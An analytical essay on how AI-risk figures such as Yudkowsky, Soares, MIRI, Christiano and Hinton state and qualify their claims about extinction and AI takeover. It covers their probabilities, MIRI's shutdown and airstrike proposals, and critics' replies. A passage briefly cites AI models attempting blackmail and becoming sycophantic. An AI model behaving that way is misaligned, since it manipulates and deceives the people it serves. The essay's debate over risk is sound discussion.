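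From the start, the book paired its bold claim with the more modest aim of getting people to take AI seriously. People often make a strong claim in the hope of a smaller effect, as when a doctor tells a patient that smoking will kill him and is pleased if he cuts down. The passage that states the book's thesis, which LessWrong's *IABIED* quotes, also gives the authors' hope of "rallying enough key decision-makers and regular people to take AI seriously". Before publication, Soares had told forum readers that he wanted public figures to start talking about the issue, so that people would no longer feel they had to discuss it in hushed tones. The modest aim does not replace the claim, and it would be a retreat to say that the title had meant "take this seriously" all along.

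But the same passage also promises to "lay out our case". If that case is weak, saying that they only wanted attention does not excuse the authors. Harms comes close to excusing them this way, but he did not write the book, and he remains very pessimistic himself. He defends the claim while lowering the standard for judging the argument behind it.

Harms comes closer to a motte-and-bailey on another point. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with strange goals will kill everyone. Harms observes that their book's title would also be true if people used an obedient AI to build a weapon that killed everyone. In a footnote, he asks whether this is a motte-and-bailey and decides that it is "adjacent" to one. He defends the move by saying that misuse supports the same conclusion, a pause in making AI more capable. Misuse may well support a pause, but it cannot repair an argument about strange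 goals, and counting any cause of death makes the title easier to defend.

Another commenter, who had reviewed the book, agreed with Harms that it should not push readers above 90%, and thought this applied to experts too. But the commenter complained that readers of a book with this title will reasonably expect at least an attempt to explain why extinction is almost certain, not just why it might happen. The commenter had hoped for a summary of what made the authors so sure. When the commenter asked Yudkowsky about this at a conference, he talked about rockets, which didn't seem to the commenter like an explanation.

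A defender of the book cited four headings from the essay *The Problem*: AI can exceed human abilities, it is very likely to pursue goals, those goals are very likely to be wrong, and building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. The critic replied that a person could accept all four and still rationally think the title far more than 1% likely to be false. That is correct, because two claims that are each only "very likely" already leave room for more than 1% doubt. The defender also said that Yudkowsky had written millions of words on the subject that nobody could easily compress. This is a fair reason to leave the full case out of a short book, but it does not explain why the book would not warn readers that the full case is elsewhere.

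The critic proposed fixing this with a disclaimer in the introduction. It would have been easy to add, and its absence is the most serious fault anyone identified in the thread. Harms's advice not to become as confident as the authors is exactly the kind of hedge that critics say researchers reserve for forums. Harms is a colleague who gave the advice after publication, so it does not show that Yudkowsky or Soares held one position in public and another among their peers, but the people who most need it are unlikely to see it.

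### Whether a weak case counts against the thesis

Harms calls it "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive. A commenter didn't understand this, since a lack of evidence sounds like a problem with the idea. Harms asked the commenter to imagine someone who, before telescopes exist, proposes a wild idea about the heavens and supports it with a convoluted philosophical argument. The listener should stay unconvinced because the idea was improbable to begin with, and a bad argument for an idea doesn't count against it.

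The commenter answered that a failed book by a leading expert is different, because such an expert would collect the best available arguments. Harms accepted that missing evidence counts against a claim when the claim predicts that evidence, but he denied that this claim did.

He asked what the adjustment would look like in terms of probability. As an invented example, suppose an expert's book would contain a convincing argument 50% of the time if its thesis were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The chances of an unconvincing book are then 50% and 80%, so finding one multiplies the odds on the thesis by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. A reader who began at 50% should fall to about 38%. A poor case can therefore be evidence against the thesis, as the commenter said, though Harms is right that it need not be strong evidence.

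He would probably choose numbers closer together, because MIRI expects agreement about the danger to be hard to reach before the danger arrives. He does say that the lack of consensus would be a strong reason to disbelieve a claim that the title is obviously true. That exception is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who call the title thesis "an easy call". They may mean it is easy for people who have studied the problem for twenty years, but many who disagree with them have studied it too.

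### The Mechanize essay

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book's title promises evidence its authors do not supply. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They complain that one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why AIs would acquire the wrong goals includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company that trains an AI named Mink. They found effectively no empirical research in that chapter to support its main claim.

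The closest thing to such evidence that Barnett and colleagues found was a list of six items in the online appendix, including an Anthropic model that attempted blackmail, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares take the list as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that flattery, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, but they don't ask for proof from a superintelligence itself, since none exists yet.

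Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable in their title. That charge is harder to sustain, because they also argue that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that as of November 2025 people rarely if ever caught one doing so. If the theory does predict that, evidence can count against it. Their real complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares claim after each surprise that the theory had allowed for it all along. This could be a retreat under challenge, but Barnett and colleagues do not compare an earlier prediction with a later reinterpretation. They allow that the old claims may have been vague from the start, which would be a weakness in the theory but not a change of position.

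*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum reply, interprets the essay as a prediction that safety research will succeed, not as an argument that nobody needs it. On that reading, the essay's three writers would presumably object to the certainty of the book's title even if the book had contained more data.

Vasco Grilo reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. One commenter objected that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Another was fairly convinced by the book authors' overall argument but thought the book had not presented it strongly. This commenter wanted the critics to answer the best version of the argument, since they were attacking the case for doom in general and not just reviewing a book.

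A third participant then asked what the best version was and how it differed from the one in the book. The participant suggested that alien preferences might not be essential to the argument, or that Yudkowsky and Soares might have explained them better in earlier writing.

The defender chose the first, in the version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents in *Superintelligence*. In that version, the AI's goals only have to differ from what humanity collectively wants, even if they are not alien, and since nobody can define what humanity wants, any superintelligence that pursues its goals hard enough will bring disaster. This avoids the objection that the bad behaviour of current models looks human, because a human-like AI with overwhelming power could be dangerous too.

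The questioner answered that this was a new argument rather than a stronger form of the old one, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would almost certainly disagree with it. They would surely accept parts of it, but alien preferences are central to the case they published, and a new argument cannot show that the published case was sound. The new argument also has a gap because, as a commenter on Harms's post pointed out, an AI might need to know every nuance of human values to create a utopia, but it needs far less to avoid killing everyone. A world run on slightly wrong values could be a disaster that people survive.

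### Criticisms of proof and of consistency

Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, complains that critics on LessWrong conflate propositions that deserve separate judgement, including that the book's arguments are sound and that the claim in its title is true. His full title says that the statement is true even if the book is "mostly false", which is possible because people can make bad arguments for a true claim. Refuting the evolution analogy therefore does not show that superintelligence would be safe. Nor would a better case made elsewhere make the book's own arguments sound.

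Most of the published criticism turns out to concern proof:

- Kraus, in Lawfare, calls the central thesis "unproven".
- *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists as its first criticism that the book doesn't argue its thesis.
- The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds that the authors prove "a fair bit less" than they state. The reviewer counts three premises that they argue at length and two equally important ones that they leave implicit.

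Neither these nor the Mechanize essay shows that the authors told the public one thing and their colleagues another. An author can be consistent and still fail to prove the point. Greenblatt's charge does concern consistency, because he says there are two different claims. So does the question Harms raised about his own use of the title.

The complaint about the missing disclaimer is harder to classify. The title accurately reflects the authors' certainty, but it may mislead readers about how much of that certainty the book can justify. A reader who assumes that the book's 60,000 words contain the authors' full reasons will trust the conclusion more than Harms thinks they should. Readers can also reject the certainty without dismissing the danger. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is unpersuaded by the thesis but happily recommends the book to a lay audience, and Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the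 risk at 2.6%, encourages his readers to look for jobs in alignment.

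## The demand to shut AI development down

Yudkowsky asked governments to stop AI development two and a half years before the book came out. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful systems. He replied in TIME magazine that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, that six months would not help, and that governments should "shut it all down". According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing.

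The article is much more specific than its slogan. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He could imagine one exception, for narrow systems trained on biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

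MIRI soon took up the same cause. By its own account, the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed, and in January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. In a communications strategy later that year, MIRI said its objective was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Yudkowsky and Soares made the same demand to a wider audience in their 2025 book.

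The demand had not softened by the middle of 2026. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) still described the organisation's work as telling people about the need for a global halt. In July, MIRI's page about itself stated that "the only reasonable response" was to stop AI development altogether until somebody had solved the alignment problem.

### What would stop, and for how long

The longer documents are less sweeping about what people would have to give up. In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted the large clusters shut down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a draft treaty that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025, proposes to halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe AI applications available. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky summarises the treaty as gathering the specialised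 chips into a limited number of data centres and using them only under international supervision.

Supervising chips is a different demand from shutting them down, because supervised chips keep running. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has published work on how to verify that AI chips are not training new models, which would be unnecessary if the chips were switched off. A reader who knows only the TIME article could reasonably think that Yudkowsky wants to take away the chatbots people already use. The phrase "stop AI development altogether" is also broader than a treaty against dangerous advances. But MIRI published the milder demand under its own name, so it is hardly a secret concession to experts.

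The demand could also extend to research on algorithms. A commenter on the communications strategy pointed out that AI also improves when researchers find better algorithms, which they test mostly in small runs. A ban on record-breaking training runs would barely slow this down. Yudkowsky's falling cap would compensate for better algorithms but would not stop people from finding them. Another commenter proposed closing the AI companies, paying experts to leave the field, and making it illegal to teach machine learning or even discuss it informally, while acknowledging how awful this sounded. MIRI did not propose this. But someone who agrees to ban giant training runs has not agreed to anything like it, and can't tell from the phrase "shut it down" how far they may have to go.

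The documents differ less about how long the halt should last. Yudkowsky wrote "indefinite" in TIME. MIRI (2024) wanted governments to halt development "for a very long time", until the world finds a realistic path forward. In a footnote to the communications strategy, MIRI added that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems. Readers of the TIME article might otherwise think Yudkowsky opposes the technology itself. The footnote clarifies the demand but doesn't contradict it, since an indefinite ban is not necessarily permanent.

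The most important qualification concerns how people would use the time a shutdown would provide. According to a footnote in Bourgon's strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not be attempting technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer), and let the resulting smarter people work out alignment. People at MIRI vary in how hopeful they are about this, according to the same footnote.

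Readers told that development should stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved" will probably imagine today's researchers finishing their work without a deadline. Soares and Yudkowsky have a much stranger plan, which depends on human enhancement technology that does not exist yet. Their plan could easily take longer, and many people who would support a pause for safety research might not support one for enhancing humans. MIRI can fairly leave the plan out of statements made on behalf of staff who disagree about it, but Yudkowsky has less of an excuse for leaving it out of the TIME article, which he signed alone.

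One forum reader asked what process the shutdown was meant to allow more time for, and whether speeding up that process might be easier than slowing AI down. A reader of MIRI's June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) asked why MIRI wasn't sponsoring more of the research that a pause would allow time for. The answer was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its main focus was making a halt more likely and improving the world's general understanding.

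### Airstrikes

Yudkowsky raised the question of force in TIME rather than keeping it for the forums, so he was not trying to make his demand sound modest to the public. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

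Over the next two days he explained on Twitter what he had meant, and the LessWrong copy of the article includes those notes. He said he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. The strike would be conventional, and the risk was that the other country might retaliate. He also conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so an alliance that struck a non-signatory would be doing something extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

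These notes add detail to the demand without changing it, because the article already mentioned countries outside the agreement and described risking a nuclear exchange, not starting one. His peers disagreed about how ordinary the proposal was. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected to calling it a treaty "with teeth", since it would mean attacking countries that had never signed. Another replied that a country which flouted the convention against biological weapons might face military action too, whether or not it had signed, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. A third mentioned Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. But as somebody soon pointed out, in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the strikes are poor evidence about what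 would happen if the cluster were in Russia or China.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He complains that opponents have invented quotations in which he calls for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. "Nuking" is false. "Bombing" is closer, since an airstrike is a bombing, but without mention of the treaty and the warnings it suggests a man with a truck bomb. He argues that such a person would achieve nothing, because other companies would buy the chips and carry on. The force he has in mind would come from states, and anyone could avoid it by not building the data centre.

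### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky's LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", is bleaker than the book's title and the TIME article, which at least describes a policy that might save people. In the post, he urged people to work towards a more dignified death, meaning that they should try to improve humanity's slim chances of survival without expecting to succeed.

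The post confused many of its readers. A MIRI colleague later tried to clear things up in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. The colleague listed things the title might mean and marked each one true or false:

- **True:** a plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in its decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low, and MIRI would act accordingly.
- **False:** everyone on the research team put that chance below about 5%.
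- **False:** MIRI would require its researchers to think in terms of death with dignity.
- **False:** MIRI had given up on reducing the risk.
- **False:** MIRI was committing itself to pessimism and would ignore good news.

The colleague cited a survey from a year earlier as evidence about the research team. Only five MIRI researchers had answered, and they evidently put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of the five gave success at least a 30% chance. The colleague also explained that the title was a joke, as was an answer in which Yudkowsky half-pretended that the whole post was an April Fool's joke. The colleague said the rest was sincere, although expressions such as "0% probability" were not strictly literal.

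Here a clarification did follow complaints, as in a motte-and-bailey, but the colleague confirmed the bleakest claim, that the people who run MIRI think humanity will probably fail. The comment withdrew only the suggestion that this was an official strategy or that everybody at MIRI agreed. So the exaggeration was in the forum post, and it concerned MIRI's views rather than Yudkowsky's. One reader replied that a post with jokes about which parts are jokes was bound to confuse people. A later defender of MIRI's honesty admitted that the post was "needlessly confusing".

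Yudkowsky changed his mind about where to put his effort. In 2021 he dismissed the hope that governments would coordinate well enough, and he later told people who held it to try banning research that makes viruses more dangerous first, since that would be much easier. When a reader brought this up after the TIME article, he answered that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but "there is just nothing else left".

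He also said in his notes on the article that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die. He implied as much in TIME, where he wrote that he and his partner would regard such a policy as a miracle. Bourgon's update was similarly frank, describing policy efforts as very unlikely to save humanity but less hopeless than the alternatives.

### From a high risk to a shutdown

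A high probability of extinction does not tell anybody what to do about it. To get from there to a worldwide shutdown, somebody has to accept roughly the following:

- If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will probably kill everyone.
- Unless governments intervene, somebody will build it before safety research catches up.
- Governments can enforce a halt everywhere, and people would use the time to make the eventual outcome safer.
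- Milder measures would not be enough.
- The halt would do less harm than it prevents, including the benefits people would lose and the danger of a war over enforcement.

People with lower estimates of the risk reject the claim that extinction is probable, but they often have other objections to a shutdown. One critic of MIRI's communications strategy put the risk below 20%. Asked why that wasn't enough to want a shutdown, the critic answered that a global pause would barely reduce the risk, and that advanced AI could greatly reduce deaths among people alive now, most of whom would otherwise die before seeing its benefits. Someone else replied that they would not accept a 20% chance of dying in the next five years in exchange for an 80% chance of a much longer life. These two people would still disagree if they agreed on every probability, because they value the outcomes differently.

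*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable", which is a reason to doubt that a halt would help. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing close to a general intelligence to experiment on, so they argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. If safety research requires studying ever more capable systems, halting the development of those systems would also halt the research. MIRI's disappointing results from those years do nothing to refute this. But the objection is much weaker against a plan to enhance human intelligence, which makes it odder that MIRI left that plan in a footnote.

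A little arithmetic shows how much depends on these other disagreements. Let *p* be the chance of extinction if development continues, and *q* the chance if the world halts and builds superintelligence later. Let *c* be the total cost of the halt, as a fraction of how bad extinction would be. The halt is worthwhile if

*p* − *q* > *c*.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% and thinks a long halt would reduce it to 5% should accept the halt if it does less than 15% as much harm as extinction, which would still be an enormous amount. Someone who puts the risk at 99% and thinks a halt would reduce it only to 98% should refuse if enforcement carries a 2% chance of a war as bad as extinction. So the person who is less afraid can have the better reason to shut everything down. The initial estimate matters mainly because it limits how much a halt could reduce the risk. For Bentham's Bulldog,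 who puts the risk at 2.6%, the reduction can't exceed 2.6 percentage points.

One of the angrier reactions to the TIME article came from a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread, who wrote that the plan makes sense for someone who puts the probability of doom above 99%, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20%. The commenter was frightened of advanced AI and supported efforts to reach international treaties, but objected to bombing Chinese data centres, which they expected to start a nuclear war. Someone who puts the probability at 20% can accept a treaty and still think this way of enforcing it is too dangerous.

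Another commenter in the thread said, more generally, that people who know their estimate is far above what most experts believe should be wary of extreme actions, even if they have already adjusted for the disagreement. But the commenter thought this applied less to Yudkowsky's article, because he was advising governments, which also hear from experts with more typical views.

MIRI tends to leave the intermediate steps out of its shortest statements. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe", and that there had "accordingly" been calls for a ban. On its page about itself, MIRI calls extinction "a live possibility" and concludes that stopping all development is the only reasonable response, but a 5% risk would also be a live possibility. The conclusion might still follow, but only if a halt would work and its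 downsides were small enough, and many of MIRI's peers disagree with it on those points.

### Asking for everything

Several people told MIRI's communications manager that MIRI should be more diplomatic and stick to opinions that politicians already take seriously. MIRI declined, explaining that policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions and would weaken a law meant to keep humanity alive until it was useless. It thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

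Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. If activists stop one coal power station, the world warms slightly less. But if governments stopped 5% of AI research, he writes, the number of deaths would not fall by 5%, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. On this view, a halt in one country would not save anyone either. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added limits on GPU exports.

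The argument works if making AI safe will take decades, because a compromise that adds only one year would be nearly worthless. It is much weaker if Greenblatt is right that AIs somewhat better than human researchers could do much of the safety work. An extra year at that stage might make a large difference, so half-measures would be worthwhile. A person's willingness to compromise therefore depends on the same technical dispute as their estimate of the risk.

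MIRI also makes a smaller request in the same document as its call for a shutdown. It wants governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI development if they ever decide to. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly agrees with making this the near-term priority but somewhat disagrees with a long halt. A campaigner could use the off-switch as a motte, asking only for the switch whenever somebody attacked the shutdown. But MIRI openly wants both, so people who support the switch know they may later have to argue against a shutdown.

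A better objection to demanding a total shutdown is that the demand conveys far more certainty than anyone has about which policy would work. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book thought that a treaty could not do what they ask of it, and that a world government would come closer to matching the threat they describe. Another sceptic thought that focusing entirely on a pause makes sense only if the pause is nearly complete and indefinite, and saw no clear way to get one. A MIRI staff member disagreed with the turn towards public communication in another footnote to the 2024 update, and would have put more effort into research that regulators could use, such as safety standards.

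In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a different proposal from people who share much of MIRI's fear: the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. That is incompatible with a halt, and a legislator choosing between the two needs a view on whether people can learn to control these systems by building them slowly, which the slogan doesn't address.

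It is also unclear whether ordinary readers take in the demand for a total shutdown. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread sent the TIME article to four friends who did not work on AI. One thought it made sense to slow development drastically until the right safety measures were in place. Another favoured safeguards, but found the article overwrought and thought its argument had gaps. The sample is very small, but these two readers came away wanting roughly what a compromise proposal would have asked for.

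## Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton: one person, several probabilities

Unlike Yudkowsky, who dislikes putting a number on doom, Christiano has given so many that even people who follow his work have mixed them up. In 2023 he quoted a few on a podcast, saw people misinterpret them, and wrote a LessWrong post, "My views on 'doom'", largely to clear up the confusion.

The podcast was probably an episode of Bankless, whose hosts asked him "What are our chances of the AI alignment doom scenario playing out?" Bankless told its subscribers that his answer "wasn't too optimistic". The question doesn't define doom, set a date or specify whether anybody tries to prevent it, so he could honestly have given any of half a dozen figures.

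People were already comparing such figures as if they measured the same thing. In March 2023 Scott Alexander listed estimates by people who worry about AI, and the SSC Podcast (2023) repeated the list. He listed Christiano at 10–20%, well below the 30% he gave for the average person working on alignment. He listed Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, at 50%, but noted that this was for "a somewhat related question".

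### Christiano's list

Christiano's post separates dying from having a bad future, because he thinks AI systems could well take over without killing everyone. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post that turned his figures into diagrams, reproduces them:

- **AI takeover: 22%.** This consists of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later.
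- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** "Powerful" means able to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11%, and other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9%.
- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years: 46%.** This includes the 22% for takeover and the 9% for deaths from other causes.

The last figure leaves

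46 − 22 − 9 = 15

percentage points for futures that go permanently wrong although no AI takes over and most people live. One commenter described these as humanity "going crazy" after it gets AI.

The first two figures are almost equal, but they overlap by only about half. Most people survive in the other half of the takeovers, and nearly half of the mass deaths happen without a takeover. Christiano's figures therefore imply a 31% chance (22 + 9) of at least one of the two disasters, though he does not list that total.

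A reporter who asked him for his P(doom) could therefore have come away with any of these stories:

| Honest answer | The question it answers | A headline it would yield |
|---|---|---|
| "About 15%" | Will AI systems that humans build take over? | One-in-seven chance that we build machines that seize control |
| "About 20%" | Will most humans die within ten years of powerful AI? | One-in-five chance that most of us die soon after AI takes our jobs |
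| "About 50%" | Will humanity ruin its future in those ten years? | Top researcher calls humanity's future a coin toss |

Christiano published all three of the headline figures in one list on one day, though seeing the headlines together can make it look as if he triples his estimate when he wants attention. Similarly, Raemon's 60% and 80% for the claim in the book's title are answers to two different questions.

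Christiano's peers also had trouble interpreting his numbers. One commenter, who put the probability of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. It was 46%, and the commenter asked what to call it, since by Christiano's account most of that risk isn't "from AI" in the sense of an AI taking over. Another commenter asked whether "dying" meant all humans, most humans, or all animals. Christiano answered that he had meant more than half of humans, and admitted that he had been imprecise in treating mass death from causes other than takeover as nearly equivalent to extinction.

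Christiano's full list of probabilities shows that he and Vitalik Buterin differ about what a disaster would look like as well as how likely one is. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given a P(doom) of about 12% and a chance of at least 9% that humans are extinct by 2050. Christiano's 46% is nearly four times Buterin's P(doom). But extinction by 2050 accounts for at least three-quarters of Buterin's figure, whereas a less extreme outcome, most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, accounts for at most about 43% of Christiano's (20 ÷ 46).

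### Half a significant figure

Christiano warned that his numbers change from day to day, usually without any new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the next. He advised readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". One significant figure distinguishes 20% from 30%, so half of one might distinguish 10% from 30% but not much finer differences. He also said that only the 15% for systems built by humans was related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring to that figure, let alone the others.

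A critic who catches him saying 33% in one place and 66% in another has therefore found very little. But the same latitude would also protect a speaker who gave legislators the top of the range and colleagues the bottom. Collecting many statements and checking whether the number depends on the audience would help distinguish the two cases. If the variation were random, colleagues would sometimes hear the higher figure.

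The conditions attached to an estimate matter more than the day it was given. A commenter on the post wanted to separate two probabilities: that things go badly if society doesn't respond effectively, and that society does respond effectively. The commenter put the first at 95% or more and hesitated to put a firm number on the second. Someone who accepted 95% for the first and put the second at 50% would get an overall risk of about 48%, close to Christiano's 46%, while disagreeing with him about almost all the assumptions behind it.

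Christiano replied that he might give takeover a 50% chance if nobody made any policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% was for takeover by systems that humans build if nobody made any effort at all, and should be compared with 15%. If people kept making no effort indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. He doubted that "no effort" was even a coherent scenario, since companies want their products to work and would do some safety research for that reason alone.

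By these figures, Christiano expected human effort to cut the risk by 70%, from 50% to 15%. A campaigner who quoted only the 50% would leave out most of what he found hopeful, and a company that quoted only the 15% would leave out how much the lower risk depended on people working to achieve it. The 50% is also easy to confuse with the 46%, but the 50% is the chance of takeover if nobody tries to prevent it, while the 46% covers all kinds of permanent damage and assumes that people do try.

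The other commenter pointed out that the 95% estimate had a different condition from Christiano's. It was conditional on people trying something and their efforts proving insufficient. A high number is much easier to defend under that condition, because people could then be saved only by luck.

### The same figures with a deadline

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). In the body of the statement, he warns of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a footnote, he puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and repeats that he has no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

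Two months later, on 9 November, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), he told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) adds that he compared the risk to a coin flip if the laboratories build as fast as they can.

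These figures are almost the same as those from 2023, which were 15% overall and about 50% if nobody restrains development. The new 15% is a far more alarming claim because it covers three years, though a reader who compared only the percentages might miss the change. The old 15% was the chance that humans would ever build systems that take over, with no date attached, so somebody could believe it while expecting those systems to be decades away.

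The new pair also fits together less comfortably. If the 15% and the coin flip both held at the same time, then the chance that the laboratories race ahead could be at most

0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3,

and that assumes no risk at all if they don't. Yet in September Christiano wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Either he had in mind an unusually reckless kind of racing, or his overall estimate had risen since September.

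Some evidence suggests that Christiano's estimate had risen. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano said on a 16 November podcast that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin also reports that Christiano's view had changed partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

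The remark is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude, 1% and 10%, and his September figure of 4% was already closer to 10% in that sense, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) nevertheless reported two days later that he had "assigned a 10% chance" to takeover within a year. It handled the roughly 50% figure better, putting the condition in its headline and warning readers that the one-year and three-year figures were for different questions.

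In Toronto, Christiano also said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die" was an AI accident. Even quoted accurately, this line could mislead people. It can be true for somebody whose estimate is well under 50%, but it suggests a much higher risk than the estimate would, because many listeners would take it to mean that AI will probably kill them. Suppose that heart disease would kill 17% of the audience, cancer 15%, an AI accident 20%, and dozens of smaller causes the rest. An AI accident would be the most likely cause of death, but four out of five people would die of something else.

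Nobody seems to have accused Christiano of giving the public scarier numbers than he gives his colleagues. The record would not support that charge, since he published the footnote himself and his lowest figures are as public as his highest. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made the opposite complaint, that public statements make the risk look too small. The commenter's examples included the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%, and the first version of Christiano's 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like". Journalists who read the essay concluded that sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely.

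The commenter could see why people give only a lower bound, which is easier to defend and enough to justify the research they want funded. But readers then remember the lowest number in the author's range and never learn the actual estimate. This misleads them, and critics of exaggeration have no reason to look for it.

### Hinton's two estimates

Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest example. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and is probably the best-known scientist to warn about AI. In a 2024 video he said of the existential threat, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He thought 10 to 20% was a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

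People on the forums would call the higher number Hinton's independent impression, which is what he would believe from his own reasoning alone. The lower number is an all-things-considered view, which gives weight to what others believe as well. (Christiano uses the phrase "all-things-considered" too, but when he explained it under his 2023 post he meant that his figures allowed for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. He wasn't describing an adjustment towards his colleagues.)

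There is a good case for adjusting. If equally capable people study the same question and reach very different answers, most of them must be wrong, and nobody has much reason to assume that the exception is themselves. As an invented example, suppose Hinton's own figure is 55% and four colleagues whose judgement he respects say 5%, 5%, 10% and 10%. A simple average gives

(55 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 10) ÷ 5 = 17%,

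which is inside the range he quotes. A legislator who wants the best available estimate should probably prefer the 17%. The result depends heavily on whom he asks, of course, and "everybody I know" is not a random sample of anyone.

People go wrong when they treat adjusted views as independent. Suppose Ann's own estimate is 60%, Ben's is 10%, and they respect each other equally, so a fair compromise is 35%. Ann adjusts first and announces 35%. Ben takes this for her own estimate and averages it with his 10%, which gives 22.5%. Ann's reasoning now counts for a quarter of his answer instead of half. If everyone does this, a field can appear to agree on a modest number that few of its members would have reached alone, and the agreement will look like evidence. People collecting expert opinions therefore need the independent impressions, even though people who have to act need the adjusted ones.

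It isn't clear from Hinton's words whether 10 to 20% is his all-things-considered view. If he accepts the argument for adjusting, then 10 to 20% is his considered belief, and he used "actually think" loosely for the figure he started with. But he may still believe the risk is above 50% and give the lower figure to avoid sounding out of step. In that case, his public figure modestly understates how high he thinks the risk is.

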